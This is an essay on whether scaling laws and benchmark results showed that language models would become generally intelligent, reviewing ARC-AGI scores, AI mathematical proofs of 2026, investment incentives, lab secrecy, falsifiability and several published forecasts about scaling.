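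| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

Larger pre-training runs had barely raised ARC-AGI scores by 2024. Scores rose sharply when developers trained models to reason at length and let them use far more compute on each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also credits systems that write small programs and adapt to a puzzle while solving it. Changing the software around the model raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 points. Better pre-training probably helped as well, but the scores don't show how much.

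Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, but a score alone doesn't show how many similar puzzles a model had trained on or how much each answer cost. In the survey of ARC systems, some with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the worry that the test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. But models from two companies now do well at exploring unfamiliar games, which is quite different from transforming a grid. Some of this skill may come from developers training the models on practice material. Even so, the claim that language models can't handle unfamiliar problems is no longer plausible.

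### Doing more with more

Krakauer and colleagues accept that language models can do a great deal, but deny that this amounts to intelligence. A calculator beats any human at arithmetic, but nobody calls it intelligent, because it can't notice that two of its procedures are alike and adapt one to a new use. A gifted mathematician, they write, is "not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". To them, intelligence means doing "more with less", or explaining more and more with a few basic ideas, such as the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. They argue that language models instead do "more with more".

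They add that people can pass on such ideas in a few words. In one line of experiments, monkeys formed a certain pattern of brain activity only after long trial-and-error training, while people could form it within minutes of hearing an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of learning in a language model.

"More with more" describes the scaling laws very well, since they quantify the extra text, model size and compute that each gain requires, but it fits later progress less well. By 2025 developers could get above chance on hard exam questions with about a hundredth of the compute that GPT-3 had needed for easier ones, which is doing more with less. An instruction also immediately changes what a language model does, without changing its parameters.

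The mathematics AI produced in 2026 is even harder to reconcile with their view. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the solutions of hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, followed in November.

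On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that turns one vector into another. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a space with infinitely many dimensions maps some smaller part of the space into itself, and Claude's paper constructs one that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

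A collection of calculators doesn't invent new constructions, and a five-page answer to a famous question is a good example of doing more with less. Krakauer and colleagues could reply that only the answer is compact, and that finding it may have taken an enormous amount of compute. That position is consistent, but it makes intelligence mostly a matter of efficiency, and a person who needed enormous resources to solve the same problem would still count as a mathematician.

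The proofs are weaker evidence of generality. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematics suits reinforcement learning better than almost any other field. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of the chasm could be an illusion, because progress is harder to see on tasks that nobody can score. But if most of it is real, concluding that a model could run a hospital because it proved a theorem would repeat the mistake people made with GPT-4's bar exam result.

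### What the evidence up to 2023 could show

Whether the systems of late 2026 are generally intelligent is a different question from whether the evidence of 2018 to 2023 had shown that they would be. There is now a strong case that they are, because they succeed in a wider range of environments than any earlier machine, solve unfamiliar puzzles and produce new mathematics. Someone who reserves "general intelligence" for systems that learn as efficiently as people do, or that are as reliable as people at open-ended work, can still deny this, though it would be odd to call these systems narrow.

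The earlier evidence hadn't shown that this would happen. The loss curves didn't measure intelligence, and the compression argument gave no way to predict how much understanding to expect at a given loss. The systems that later succeeded also depended heavily on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 did not cover. People who expected general intelligence from scaling deserve credit for a better forecast than those who called language models a dead end, though the evidence at the time did not establish that forecast.

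The fifth claim was therefore premature when people made it. The gains up to 2023 amounted to broad skill with text and some ability to pick up a task from a few examples. That was a large step towards generality, larger than many critics acknowledged. But the models of that period failed almost completely on ARC, the test Chollet designed to separate learning from prior knowledge.

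## How the conclusion became a working belief, and whether it could have been refuted

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, and few researchers paid much attention. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued for scale that year in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, noted that OpenAI published no blog post and that much of the little public discussion was dismissive. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalled people scoffing at the waste of training a model over a hundred times the size of GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. But in a June 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT’s Origins, and Building AI Hardware* (2025), Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Sam Altman that the value of scaling laws was now "taken as basic truth".

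### A belief older than the curves

Gwern had expected the gains from larger models to start fading by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion and still followed the scaling curve, which changed his mind. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he described intelligence as simple neural units and learning algorithms "applied to diverse experiences at a (currently) unreachable scale".

He also suggested why more text might lead a network to understand something rather than just memorise it. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take, so at first it memorises. But the list of sums grows with the training text, while the procedure stays the same size. Eventually the procedure takes less space than the list and becomes the more efficient way to predict the text. This explains why a jump might happen, but not at what size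 it would happen. Gwern asked how anyone could predict "what emerges when" and had no answer.

At OpenAI, the belief came before the evidence. In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024), Altman said the company's founders believed that deep learning worked and got better with scale, and had a "religious level of belief" that the improvement wouldn't stop. They didn't yet know how predictable the improvement was, and the scaling results that persuaded them to keep going came a few years later. Altman also gave a purely strategic reason for focusing on scale, which was that OpenAI had far less money than DeepMind and so had to concentrate on one approach.

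A commentary excerpted in OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* shortens Altman's words so that "predictably" seems to be one of the founding beliefs, which is the opposite of what he said.

Altman was looking back on a bet that had succeeded, and hindsight has probably made the early strategy look more single-minded than it was. In the Singju Post interview, he remembered staff working on video games and a robotic hand that could barely handle a Rubik's Cube, and sitting around trying to think of papers to write. After OpenAI showed Elon Musk GPT-1, Musk wrote that the company had a 0 percent chance of success.

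### Why a predictable loss attracted money

A company can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute it needs to reach a given loss. Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that this lowers the risk of building large models, because "a predictable amount can be invested for a relatively predictable return". The return on most speculative research is unpredictable. They thought the argument held even though nobody could predict particular abilities, because many businesses depend on average performance. The owner of a search engine, for example, doesn't need to know which queries a better model will improve, as long as it improves many of them.

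Suppose a company has 1,000 possible uses for a model, and each has a 10 percent chance of becoming practical with the next model. If the chances are independent, about 100 uses will become practical, and the total will probably be between 80 and 120. The company can plan around that total without knowing which uses it will include. But if all the uses depend on one skill, such as following long instructions, either nearly all of them will become practical or hardly any will. The company also can't get the 10 percent figure from the loss curve.

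Ganguli and colleagues wrote that a company can calculate its return only if it finds a valuable output that improves smoothly as the loss falls. They gave one small example, in which larger language models made better recommendation systems without being trained specifically for that task.

Knowing how much input an improvement will require also doesn't make the improvement worthwhile. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that people would normally conclude that an approach was scaling badly if each visible improvement required exponentially more input. And a lower loss may not be what customers want most. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower score on Anthropic's capability index.

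Companies invested anyway, partly for prestige and to attract researchers. Ganguli and colleagues found a spike in announcements of models with 100 billion to 530 billion parameters about a year after GPT-3. The models came from companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea. In 2020, Gwern had thought that few organisations would change their approach, let alone start an "arms race".

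The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that by February 2025 investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that more data and chips would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). That probably overstates how much of the money was a bet on AGI, because companies also need chips to serve existing customers. Altman said a few months later that ChatGPT had become the fifth-biggest website in the world.

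### Whether the trend fulfilled itself

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often say the law was partly self-fulfilling, because chip makers planned their products and spending around it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared scaling laws to Moore's law in late 2024, saying both were empirical observations and not physical laws.

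What people believe has little effect on the relation between loss and compute. A network trained on a given text with a given method reaches the same loss whatever its investors think. Engineers who expect a run to fit the curve may keep adjusting the settings until it does, but they can't get a lower loss than the method allows.

Confidence in scaling affected the pace of progress. It brought in money, which paid for more compute and better models, and those models increased the confidence. A graph of ability over time therefore partly reflects how much people were willing to spend. If investors had lost interest in 2021, the loss curve would have been just as valid, but models would have improved more slowly.

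The same confidence drew resources away from the alternatives. DeepMind had trained a single network called Gato to play games, chat and control a robot arm. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern wrote that this work ended when Google merged its AI laboratories and told DeepMind to build a rival to ChatGPT. Nobody knows how well a much larger Gato would have done. University researchers could not easily explore other approaches at a similar scale either. In early 2022, the largest freely downloadable language models had 6 to 20 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of companies' models. Scaled-up language models beat other approaches partly because few of those approaches had comparable budgets.

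### What secrecy did to outside checking

Until 2022 the leading laboratories published enough for outsiders to find their mistakes. Besiroglu's team could correct Hoffmann's formula by measuring the positions of data points in a published graph. OpenAI then withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute, and its main competitors became similarly secretive. Academics could still test scaling laws on small models and on the larger ones that some companies released, but not on the most advanced closed models.

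This made an argument in late 2024 almost impossible to settle. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, describes three news reports in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all had problems with their next models. The commentary in OODA Loop went further and said the new models were less powerful than the scaling laws had predicted. But the laws predict loss, and outsiders didn't know the loss or the compute of those models.

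Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic released some of the losses, and GPT-4.5's was about 3 percent lower than GPT-4o's. Outsiders still can't tell whether GPT-4.5's loss should have been even lower, because they don't have the compute figures for both models.

The same commentary criticized the growth of one scaling law into three, for pre-training, post-training and the time a model spends on a problem. If supporters add a new law whenever an old one falls short, no result can count against scaling. Adding laws is reasonable if each makes its own predictions, but outsiders could not derive any from OpenAI's first graphs for reasoning models because the compute axes had no numbers.

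### A weak hypothesis and a strong one

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the scaling hypothesis into two versions. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law in compute. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They call the weak version "falsifiable yet uninteresting", because nobody would care much about loss if it were unrelated to ability. The strong version is the one that matters, but they argue that no result could refute it in its current form.

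Even the weak version of the hypothesis is harder to test than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest. They say the size of the exponent should be between 0.1 and 0.35. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 for compute, which is below that range, so taken literally, the range would make the best-known evidence for the hypothesis count against it. In Hoffmann's formula, the part of the loss above the floor has an exponent of about 0.178, which is within the range. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also write that the hypothesis would be false if the loss stopped falling, but any law with a floor predicts that the curve will eventually flatten. A proper test has to state the text, the training method and the expected loss in advance, as OpenAI did internally for GPT-4.

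The strong version has a different problem. If the claim is only that some larger model will have some new ability, a disappointing model can't refute it. A supporter can answer that the next model will be larger, or that nobody has yet tried the input that would reveal the new ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this reliance on unpredictability "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". Some cognitive scientists also describe human abilities as emergent, but they start from abilities people are known to have and try to explain how these arise.

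Supporters of scaling could reply with a forecast that names a task, a date and a score. In 2021, for example, someone could have predicted that a model with ten times GPT-3's compute would score at least 60 percent on the Word in Context test by the end of 2022. That would have been easy to check, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for exact predictions that researchers register in advance. But the strong hypothesis includes the claim that new abilities are unexpected, so supporters who predict an ability have to drop that part of it.

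Researchers could predict how many abilities will appear and still be surprised by which ones. When Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-bench tasks in 2022, they found 45 on which no model had beaten chance. Someone could have predicted that the next major model would beat chance on at least 15 of them. If it had done so on only two, that would have been evidence against the strong hypothesis. GPT-4 could not have tested this prediction, though, because OpenAI had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench in its training text.

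Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that researchers know what to measure. Psychologists have a reason to test whether apes understand other minds, because apes evolved to cooperate and compete with one another. Nobody has a similar account of what a language model's abilities are for. This is a serious problem for a forecast that a model will be as intelligent as a person, but much less of one for a forecast that it will prove a particular theorem, because mathematicians can check the proof without a theory of machine intelligence.

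Many well-known forecasts are too vague to score. Marcus quotes Musk's 2024 prediction of AI "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025, which has a date but no test. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which people could solve but the leading models of March 2026 could not, would count against it, but Musk could choose a different test. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence was "possible" within "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from that essay end in late 2032, but if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, his forecast won't be refuted, because he said only that it was possible.

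Deciding whether a forecast came true can be difficult even when it names a task and a date. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better" than they do. Marcus counted this as a failure in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) because AI had not replaced a single radiologist. But Hinton's forecast was about how well computers would read scans, not how many radiologists they would replace.

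### Four forecasts compared with the record

The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted most of the argument for scaling. Nost agreed that the loss would keep falling and might reach its floor, and that a model at the floor would have a large share of human abilities. But nost disputed how soon the important abilities would arrive. They might come only with the last small drop in loss before the floor, and that drop might take far more compute than people could afford.

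The post predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language tasks but would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. They would get better at writing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, "and little will come of it".

The forecast about language tasks has held up well. The one about reasoning was badly wrong, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 show. Yet the post gave a good reason to expect more: prompting is a poor way to find out what a model can do, because the model is trained to continue a text, not to get the answer right. A researcher who wants to find out what a mouse knows about a maze puts food at the end. Reinforcement learning later did something similar by rewarding models for correct answers, and their reasoning improved greatly.

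In a comment on the post, a user called janus predicted another kind of jump, in which steady improvement would suddenly make long tasks practical. Raising a model's success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises its chance of completing a 100-step task from 37 to about 90 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues later used the same arithmetic to argue that many jumps came from the way tasks were scored. Models can complete increasingly long tasks, which fits janus's prediction, though janus gave no date or threshold.

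Marcus wrote in Nautilus in March 2022 that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and might be approaching diminishing returns. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than its predecessors, and the loss of OpenAI's models was still falling in 2026. The first power laws had already shown diminishing returns to compute, so that part of his forecast would have been true at any time.

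Some of his reasons were better than his forecast. He was right that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that scaling laws are not like the law of gravity. He also noted that larger models were not improving much in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. This was a weakness of pre-training at the time, but human feedback later made models more truthful and reinforcement learning made them better at reasoning.

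Marcus also expected AI to need symbol manipulation, meaning the use of explicit rules like those in algebra and ordinary computer programs. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* points out that laboratories have since given their models tools such as Python interpreters. That partly supports him, although a neural network still controls when and how the tools are used.

Marcus later described his claim differently, telling Communications of the ACM in an interview that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". That claim has held up better than the suggestion that deep learning was already reaching its limits. Marcus complains that Altman and others ridiculed him for the essay, while Altman remembers leading researchers treating it as bad even to express OpenAI's belief in scale.

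Gwern's predictions of May 2022 were more specific and mostly covered the next two years. These are some of them:

| Prediction in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* | What happened |
|---|---|
| PaLM will remain the largest dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token | Apparently right, but leading laboratories stopped publishing sizes |
| Letting models write out their reasoning, and training them on their own best answers, will bring further large gains | Right, most clearly with reasoning models from late 2024 |
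| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden advance | Right, though the most famous proofs came in 2026 |
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong within a year, after ChatGPT |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Wrong by 2026, when Waymo's system had covered over 200 million miles |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them | Not shown by 2025, according to Gwern, because researchers had turned to other work |

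He had a sound reason for the first prediction, Hoffmann's finding that large models needed more text. He was also right that people were using existing models crudely and could get much more out of them. Better use of models contributed more to later progress than a simple extrapolation of the loss curve would suggest.

Gwern later called the forecast about public access "the most important wrong prediction", but excused it, saying nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's popularity. His other big mistake, in 2020, was doubting there would be an arms race. Both times he misjudged how companies would behave, and he was better at predicting the technology.

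Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most cautious of the four forecasts. In 2024 they saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They thought developers might be able to scale up by another factor of a hundred or so, or might already be finished. The forecast about AGI has held up, but mainly because it was limited to scaling alone. The most capable systems of 2026 also depend on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and since every laboratory uses some methods besides scaling, the forecast could hardly have failed.

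One reason they gave was that customers wanted cheaper models, so companies had little incentive to keep making them bigger. That fits Anthropic's disclosure in 2026 that most of its new models had needed less training compute than outsiders had assumed. Another was that developers were running out of good text. In *Will scaling work*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had already invented a sceptic who expected high-quality text to run out within a year. A shortage of text may have changed how laboratories train models, but it did not stop the loss from falling.

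They were wrong to doubt that models could do much beyond the tasks in their training data, because in 2026 models produced proofs that no training text contained. They did expect models to improve through their own practice in a few fields, such as writing code. Those fields turned out to include research mathematics, so the exception is much more important than it seemed in 2024.

### Whether the age of scaling is over

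Ilya Sutskever describes an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025, followed by a return to research. His view carries weight because he had been one of the strongest believers in scaling. Narayanan and colleagues name him among the industry insiders whose views had changed by late 2024. He argues that simply making the same recipe bigger is no longer enough, not that scale has stopped mattering, and he expects the new research to use very large computers.

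The success of reasoning models supports Sutskever's account, but the loss figures are harder to fit into it. OpenAI's loss fell much faster after February 2026 than in the four years before, so pre-training improved fastest just after the age of scaling had supposedly ended. Pachocki expects further drops in loss to bring important new abilities, and Raschka also sees no plateau in pre-training. The faster fall would still support Sutskever if it came mostly from better methods, but we can't tell from OpenAI's figures whether it did.

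The dates are also too neat, because Hoffmann's correction and the first reasoning models both came from research done during the age of scaling. The periods make more sense as a claim that laboratories were mainly short of chips and money before 2025 and are now short of ideas.

The claim that ideas are now scarcer than compute could be tested. If it is true, laboratories with smaller budgets should sometimes produce the best model, and compute should explain less of the difference between the leading models than it used to. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier up to March 2025. A similar analysis of 2026 models would show whether that has changed, but the companies would first have to disclose how much compute they used.
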